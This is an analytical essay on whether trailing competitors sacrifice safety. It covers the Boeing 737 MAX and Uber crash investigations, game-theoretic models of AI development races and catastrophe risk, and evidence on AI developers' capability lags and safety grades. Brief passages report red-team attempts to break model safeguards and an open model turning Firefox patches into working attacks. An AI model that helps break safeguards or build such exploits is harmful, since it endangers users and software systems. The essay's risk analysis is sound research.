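According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the head of American Airlines told Boeing's chief executive in the spring of 2011 that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. By August, Boeing had changed its mind about designing a new aircraft and launched a 737 with new engines, later called the 737 MAX. An industry analyst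 estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Most pilots did not know that the software existed. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

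The committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months investigating and received about 600,000 pages of records. They found that Boeing engineers had raised concerns about the single sensor and repeated activation, but that Boeing had dismissed these concerns or failed to deal with them properly. They also found several cases in which efforts to control costs and keep to the schedule had endangered passengers. One of the programme's main principles was that pilots who already flew the 737 should not need simulator training.

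The evidence that competition with Airbus caused these decisions is less direct. The committee's summary describes "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, but its source for this, and for the phone call from American Airlines, is a *New York Times* article. The accident investigations, as the committee summarises them, explain how the sensor and MCAS brought the aircraft down and raise questions about maintenance at Lion Air. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, pointed to countdown clocks that managers had installed in conference rooms. The clocks are evidence of a tight schedule, but Larsen's conclusion that the schedule came before safety is an interpretation.

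The House committee also records other explanations, including the view of current and former employees that financial goals gradually displaced engineering after Boeing merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Investigators had already found similar failures in the 787, which Boeing began developing years before the A320neo appeared. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later criticised Boeing's safety assumptions and the government's oversight. If the same problems existed before Airbus took the lead in fuel efficiency, falling behind cannot be their only cause.

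Boeing was behind Airbus only in that Airbus had offered a more efficient aircraft first. By the time regulators approved the MAX in 2017, Boeing had delivered thousands of 737s and had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX. It also did not appear to be short of money. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. But it was losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787 it built, so it badly needed another aircraft to be profitable.

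Boeing made the cautious commercial choice by updating a proven aircraft, much as Airbus had done. Developing a new one would have been a gamble, since it would have cost more and taken longer but might have given Boeing a decisive advantage over Airbus. Tournament theory predicts that a trailing competitor will accept a wider range of possible commercial results, but Boeing did not. Its case is better evidence that a company may neglect safety while hurrying to protect its existing business.

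### Uber's driverless car

Uber set up its driverless-car unit in 2015, six years after Google began the project that became Waymo. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the unit's test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her previous positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. By then it could not avoid a collision,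 and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of the impact.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

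Three of the NTSB's findings bear on whether Uber had traded safety for speed.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made recording simpler, and that having one person per car let it run more test cars. This is the clearest sign of a trade-off between speed and safety, although watching the road had not been the second person's job. A second person might still have discouraged the operator from watching television.

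**The disabled braking system.** The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo said it was disabled because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash. It could presumably have done so earlier, but the NTSB did not find that it had left the work undone to save time.

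Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. It already knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in the 11 months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but it checked the cameras in its cars only occasionally.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention Waymo or competition. Consumer Reports went further in criticising Uber's haste, saying in a statement quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber Scalded for 'Outrageous Safety Lapses' in 2018 Pedestrian Death* (2019) that Uber had tested the system on public streets long before it was safe. That criticism concerns the technology's readiness and doesn't establish why Uber was in a hurry. Wanting more test cars is consistent with trying to catch up, but a leader might want more too.

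### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Investigators examined Boeing and Uber so thoroughly because of their crashes, and choosing cases because they ended in accidents can create a false pattern. Suppose an industry has 80 companies that are behind and 20 leaders, and one company in ten has a serious accident whatever its position. Eight of the ten accidents will then happen at companies that are behind. Someone who studied only the accidents might conclude that trying to catch up is dangerous, even though position made no difference.

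Investigators who look for commercial pressure after an accident are likely to find it, since most companies have budgets and deadlines. Companies whose products have never hurt anyone may also have countdown clocks in their offices.

A fairer test would include trailing companies that took precautions. When Uber cut back to one operator, General Motors' driverless-car company, Cruise, was using two, according to Fortune (2019). If Waymo was the leader, Cruise was also behind. This comparison covers only one precaution, so it does not show that Cruise was safer overall.

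Uber's own behaviour after the crash is more informative. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, which must have left it further behind, and it was much more careful when it resumed. The table uses details from the NTSB.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in each car | One | Two |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off in driverless mode | On |
| Emergency braking when a crash is unavoidable | No | Yes |
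| Checks on the driver's attention | Occasional review of video | Camera that sounds an alarm |
| Safety department | None | Separate from development and testing |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber improved its precautions after the crash even though its competitive position had probably worsened, so being behind did not by itself determine how careful it was. The crash had made carelessness riskier for the company. Arizona had suspended its permission to test, the NTSB was investigating, and a second death might have ended the programme. The less profitable airlines that replaced their aircraft after an accident may have reasoned similarly.

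Leading companies cut corners too. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at a Texas City refinery owned by BP, then one of the world's largest oil companies. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, investigators blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. The metal mines that became more dangerous when prices rose were not struggling either.

These counterexamples are also hand-picked. They disprove the rule that trailing companies always neglect safety and leaders never do, but they can't show which group neglects safety more often. To find out, researchers would have to choose companies by their competitive position, before knowing which had accidents, and then compare their precautions. Ostler's study of liver transplants came close by comparing newer and smaller centres with established ones, whether or not anyone had accused them of wrongdoing.

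The studies of airlines and workplaces also include companies that had no accidents, so they largely avoid the problem. They are reasonable evidence that a shortage of cash makes companies less safe. A company that is behind and short of cash may therefore be more dangerous than its rivals, but these studies provide little evidence about one that is behind and has plenty of money.

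## Models of AI races

An accident at an airline or a refinery rarely harms the company's competitors. Some researchers fear that an accident with a very powerful AI could kill everyone, including its developers and their rivals. There are no records of races with that kind of danger, so economists and AI researchers have studied them with mathematical models.

In most of these models, a developer moves faster by cutting corners on safety. Tournament theory is about a different choice, whether to accept a wider spread of results. The models generally leave that choice out, so they don't test the theory directly. They can show whether a developer who is behind has a reason to be less careful, and whether that developer's carelessness causes the disaster.

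### Capability minus safety

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety has no effect on the outcome, because only the first AI counts.

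A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team dislikes a rival succeeding. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that each team knows only its own capability. Let n be the number of teams and s(x) the safety that a team with capability x chooses. If stronger teams end up with higher scores, a team with capability x wins when all its rivals are weaker, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

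A small cut in safety, ε, has a cost and a benefit. The cost is that a team that would have won anyway now has a more dangerous AI, which loses it ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹ on average. The benefit is that the team may overtake a rival that was slightly ahead. Each extra unit of capability raises a team's score by 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the slope of s(x), so the cut is worth as much as ε/(1 − s′(x)) of extra capability. It raises the chance of winning by

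ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))μⁿ⁻¹]

A rival with nearly the same score has nearly the same safety, so overtaking it changes the team's payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which simplifies to

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x))

A straight line, s(x) = kx, solves this equation if ke(n − 1) = 1 − k. The result is

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1)

up to the maximum of 1.

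With two teams and e = 0.5, each team's safety is two-thirds of its capability. A team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one with 0.6 chooses 0.4. The weaker team is less careful because it rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness. Trailing players in the simulated AI race had the same incentive, since only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

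But the stronger team still wins, by 0.3 to 0.2, so nobody uses the weaker team's AI, which would have had a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The danger comes from the stronger team, which would have chosen complete safety if it had no rival.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that luck plays no part once the teams' capabilities are set. In a real race the weaker team might sometimes win by chance, and then its lower safety would matter too.

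### When teams can see each other's capability

Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team, and s the leader's safety. To win, the second team has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The second team is indifferent when

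s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which gives

s = Δ/e

again up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake it.

If e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team would have to drop to 0.3 to win, for a payoff of 0.3, the same as if it lost. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of 0.5 and get a payoff of 0.5, rather than the 0.4 it would get by losing.

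| Leader's advantage (e = 0.5) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

In this model, the trailing team raises the chance of disaster by making the leader less careful, and this effect grows as the gap narrows. Helping the second team move from 0.3 behind to 0.1 behind would double the chance of disaster, even though the same team would win. The biathlon model also predicted the most risk-taking in close races, but in that model both competitors took more risk because either could win.

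Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can be dangerous. The table, which uses their formulas, shows the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Maximum capability, μ | Dislike of a rival's success, e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

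Teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability, because a weak team then doesn't know it is weak and a leader doesn't know a rival is close. Danger also falls when μ is higher, because differences in capability are then larger and cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

### Does the wish to survive restrain developers?

Developers would die in a disaster that killed everyone, which seems to give them a strong reason to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues already include this reason in their model, because a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Whether it is strong enough to make teams careful depends on e, the level of enmity between them.

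Suppose a developer could win with a safety level of p, and that otherwise a rival will win with a safety level of q. The developer prefers to win if

p > (1 − e)q

If the rival's safety is 0.9 and e is 0.1, the developer will try to win only if its own safety would be above 0.81. If e is 0.9, it will try at anything above 0.09, which means it would accept almost a 91% chance of disaster rather than let the rival win with a 10% chance. The wish to survive restrains developers who mind a rival's success only a little, but has little effect on those who see it as almost as bad as death. Like the owners of an insolvent company, a developer with e close to 1 has almost nothing to lose by taking risks.

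A careless rival also weakens the restraint. If e is 0.5 and the rival's safety level is 0.3, the developer prefers to win whenever its own safety level is above 0.15.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, considers whether two sides could agree not to build a dangerous AI at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other does. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss from a disaster and p the chance of one. If the other side holds off, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD and holding off is worth 0, so a developer should hold off if

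p > W / (W + D)

If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to cancel the expected gain from winning, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

That calculation assumes the rival also holds off building. The table shows a developer's average payoff if winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and a disaster is worth −9 and has a 20% probability. If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

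| | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds off** | 0 | −2.6 |
| **Developer builds** | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Each developer wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. If each developer trusts the other to stop, survival is a good reason to stop, but otherwise both may build.

Developers may also value winning more than they do in the essay's examples. A reader commented that building a superhuman AI quickly could let the individuals in charge live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

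Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which one side is certain to deploy a powerful AI if the other doesn't. Let V be the AI's value, π the probability that it is safe, D each side's loss from a disaster and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

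Suppose π is 0.8, D is 200 and I is 10. If V is 40, the expected payoff is −18 from going first and −40 from going second, so the developer deploys even though it expects a loss. It will deploy at any V above 12.5, but its expected payoff from deploying is positive only when V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5.

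This result depends heavily on assuming that the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would wait, the developer in the example should wait too, because deploying would yield −18 and waiting would yield 0. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer with more research time, but the comparison leaves out the safety that waiting would add.

Fear of a disaster can even make a developer deploy sooner. Suppose it believes that its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first reduces the expected loss from a disaster by 20, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even if its AI earned nothing. This motive grows with the size of the possible disaster.

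Tan also suggests that a trailing developer may release an unsafe system first if it learns that its rival is about to deploy. This is the closest thing in these models to a losing team's last desperate pass. But Tan argues for it informally rather than deriving it from the equations, in which the two sides are identical.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers copy strategies that have done well for others. A careless developer works v times as fast as a careful one, but loses everything with probability p. If the prize for finishing is large and can be won soon, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when p is above 1 − 1/v. But a careless developer who races a careful one can win the whole prize, so care spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If v is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, carelessness spreads even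 though all the developers would gain from being careful. Above 78%, the risk of losing everything is high enough for care to spread. The people in the AI-race experiment did not follow this pattern, since they chose the unsafe option equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

### A leader that waits for its rival

In most of the models so far, developers make one choice and cannot respond to their rivals' later moves. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety research can cope with AI up to a capability level called the safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. When the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

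The risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A trailing firm can therefore develop as fast as possible without adding to the risk, as long as it stays behind.

Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which a trailing firm always races. The leader may slow down or pause until its rival catches up, and then both advance at the same speed as the safety threshold. The trailing firm's haste makes the leader more willing to wait. But if the frontier is too far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races too.

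A trailing firm's speed is therefore a poor sign of recklessness in this model. But the model leaves out the danger from a trailing firm's AI that is less capable than the leader's and less carefully made. If such an AI could cause a disaster, the trailing firm's race to catch up would no longer be harmless.

Firms can keep to the safe speed only if that is worth at least as much to them as racing. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed and shrink at a rate of β times its rival's, where α is larger than β. It discounts future profits at a rate r. If both firms advance safely at speed g, the value of each dollar of current profit is

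1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh represent the growing danger by an effective hazard, λ_eff, which is the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the firms' value by the same amount. Each dollar of current profit is then worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ_eff)

The safe speed is worth at least as much as racing when

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

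The right side is the extra profit growth from racing. When the hazard is lower than this, each firm prefers to race, and the firms cannot sustain the safe speed.

Firms may still race when the condition holds. If a rival never slows down, the rival's progress will hurt a firm's profits whether or not the firm races, so the firm compares the danger only with the growth from its own work. Racing remains an equilibrium until λ_eff exceeds (1 − g)α.

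For example, suppose α is 40% a year, β is 20% and g is one-half. If the effective hazard is below 10% a year, the firms race. Between 10% and 20%, they may race or advance safely, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 20%, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but advancing safely is.

These firms therefore hold back for the sake of their own survival only when the danger is high. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, both would still race, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be 39%. The firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms would slow down more readily if they also counted losses to society.

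Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's new models stay hidden for a time before it deploys them, it can race secretly and build a lead before its rival can react. In the example, if the firms discount future profits at 30% a year and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 11%, they can keep to the safe speed only if this delay is at most about six months. The limit rises to about 13 months at a hazard of 12%, and to just over three years at 15%. Above 20%, they can keep to the safe speed however long the delay.

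Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy because the teams in their model choose only once. A leader that knows a rival is close cuts corners, and neither team can reward the other for being careful. When firms can respond to each other, a firm can reward its rival for slowing down, but only if it can see that the rival has done so.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that would stop for good if their rivals did. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic indicated that this was their preference too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop in time to limit the danger. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster, and they are certain to do so if each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. When trust is moderate, finding out faster can also do harm, because each firm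 may wait for the other to stop first.

### More developers and faster races

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and an AGI is more likely to cause a disaster.

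Armstrong and colleagues' model shows one reason for this. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses 0.5 in a race of two and 0.25 in a race of four. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to affect it.

Adding teams can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on μ. If each team knows only its own capability and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when μ is 5. The chance falls when μ is 5 because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that wins.

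Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a certain number of firms, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In Tan's model, developers deploy at an expected loss for the same reason.

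Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the model, a company that is a year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
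|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common speed limit | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three companies would race at that speed. The comparison between the rows is more useful. In the model, ending the competition for the prize removes most of the danger, even though each company still ignores the harm its speed does to the others.

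All the companies in Gan's model are equally advanced, so a race can be very dangerous even when nobody is behind. For the same reason, the difference in danger between a race with two companies and a race with four doesn't show whether a trailing company would be less careful than the leader.

### Sharing the prize, paying for the danger and limiting the field

If developers cut corners because losing is so much worse than winning, one remedy is to make losing less bad. Under a *windfall clause*, companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Let τ be the share of profits that the winner gives away, and let d measure how much the companies dislike that use of the money, on the same scale as e. The companies then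 behave as if e had fallen to

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

In the earlier example, where e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6. If d is 0.2 and the winner has to give away about 45% of its profits, the effective value of e falls to 0.3 and the leader can choose complete safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.91, because it no longer faces a 40% chance of disaster. The trailing company's payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.64.

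Both companies would therefore want to sign. In this example, the leader benefits from some version of the clause if d is at most about 0.63. But the leader gains only because it knows how dangerous the race is. A company that wrongly thought its AI was safe would see signing as giving away a large sum for nothing in return. The winner might also refuse to pay, and Bova and colleagues cite a concern that it could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They suggest that the promise take effect only if every competitor signs.

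Tan finds that sharing the prize can also prevent premature deployment. With the earlier values for safety, disaster and cost, the loser would have to receive about 44% of the prize for the two sides to wait as long as is jointly best for them.

The alternative is to impose an extra penalty on the first developer if it causes a disaster. In Tan's model, this has the same effect as sharing the prize if the penalty is twice each side's loss, or 400 in the example. The penalty has to be that large because the disaster hurts both sides. Harm to everyone else would justify a larger one.

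Nobody could collect a fine after a disaster that killed everyone, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate. A deposit would also deal with the problem of limited liability, since a developer close to bankruptcy has little to fear from a fine it can't pay. Tan accepts that no company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and that a developer who expects to lose everything by coming second might deploy anyway and forfeit the deposit. Smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments, especially where the possible disaster is serious but survivable.

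Reducing the number of developers is another option. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could help too, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. However, restricting developers can have other drawbacks. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits.

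Developers could also publish their discoveries. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable slow down to the speed they jointly prefer, because none of them can get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, equally capable teams would choose no safety, because any team could still win by cutting corners. Publishing therefore helps only if it removes the reward for finishing first. Gan also acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

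A company can also slow down on its own, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its rivals should slow down too if it can convince them that it will be more careful. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is large compared with what each company would keep without winning it. Even when one company slows to the speed the companies would jointly prefer, its rivals slow only part of the way, so a rule that binds every company reduces the danger much more than one company slowing down alone.

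## AI developers behind the frontier

If real AI companies resemble the ones in these models, those behind the frontier should take bigger gambles than the leaders or be less careful about safety. Outside reviewers do give trailing developers worse safety grades. But the companies also differ in size, home country and founders' beliefs. The leaders have also weakened some of their safety promises.

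### What second place is worth

Tournament theory predicts that competitors take the most risk when the first prize is much larger than the second. Two companies are doing very well at the top of the AI market, and SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* refers to an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". OpenAI's annualized revenue alone was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal.

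Companies further back can also find customers. Many of them release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, while the leaders mostly keep their models closed and charge for access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September, the top four models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. A developer can therefore sell a slightly worse model at a lower price, so the market is not winner-take-all.

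The prize may still become winner-take-all. If an AI could do most of the work of building its successor, a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. President Trump seems to expect something similar, and wrote in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that the leading developers must outpace their competitors to profit from it. A company that expects the prize to become winner-take-all may gamble even if second place pays well today.

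So far, no lead has been permanent. OpenAI was ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By December 2026, the best publicly available model came from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021.

If a developer fails commercially, its investors bear most of the loss. If its AI injures other people, limited liability caps what the owners can lose, whether the developer is ahead or behind. Anthropic had a market value of about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. If Anthropic's AI caused $10 trillion of damage, the shareholders could lose their whole investment and most of the damage could still go uncompensated.

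### How many months behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index to the open-weight model's release.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
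| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

A developer's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

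The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cybersecurity skills. The best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models.

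These figures leave out Meta's and xAI's closed models. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The index did not include Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, said the same month that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

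Developers can see their rivals' public models but not their private ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached their public models' scores earlier, with models they had not released. A follower that thinks it is three months behind may therefore be much further behind.

A model several months behind the frontier can still do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarised an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a follower adds no danger while it stays behind therefore does not hold for some kinds of harm.

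### Safety grades and capability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI developers about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous capabilities and whether they protect whistleblowers. A score of 4.0 is an A. The table also shows the December scores from the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

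| Developer | Capability in late 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At the frontier | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | At or near it | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | At or near it | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Behind | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Behind | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Behind | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | Behind | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
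| DeepSeek | Behind | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Behind | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

The three most capable developers have the three best scores, with a large drop between Google DeepMind and Meta. The scores of the five trailing companies that appear in both editions fell by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.04 for the leaders. However, in July the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel, so some of the change may not reflect what the companies did.

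The index also leaves out some important followers. Moonshot, which makes the best open model, has no grade, and neither does Amazon.

Direct tests of models give more mixed evidence. In July 2026 the safety research organisation FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while xAI's and Google's did not. If a developer's position in the race explained the results, Google's should have held too. In another tracker's comparison of how models behave when they act on their own, open-weight models did worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

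### xAI and Meta

The studies of airlines and factories found that a shortage of cash can make companies less safe. xAI and Meta both have wealthy owners, so they are a better test of whether being behind has its own effect on safety.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI's score fell by 0.52, the second-largest drop in the index. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. Some reviewers thought xAI's published safety framework contained useful thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't specify who must act when a model crosses one, or how crossing one would affect the decision to release the model. xAI had also published no tests of how well its models could carry out AI research, and for the first time it didn't answer the institute's survey.

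Reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to digitally undress people without their consent. This failure is poor evidence that xAI gave up safety for speed. Skipping tests might get a model to market sooner, but allowing such images does not speed up research. A company might be lax because it hopes to attract users who want fewer restrictions, or because it does not care enough to prevent the abuse.

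Meta's score rose by 0.22 over the same period. The company published a more detailed framework, tested its models more widely and offered rewards for finding flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. Reviewers still found serious faults. Meta had not tested whether its models could manipulate people, its framework gave the board no power over releases, and it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising Meta.

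Meta and xAI both trailed, but Meta improved on safety and xAI got worse, so being behind does not determine how a developer treats safety. It might still make carelessness more likely, but two companies are too few to show whether it does. Approaching legal deadlines may explain some of Meta's progress. The institute notes that five developers, including Meta and xAI, published or updated their frameworks as American and European rules were about to take effect.

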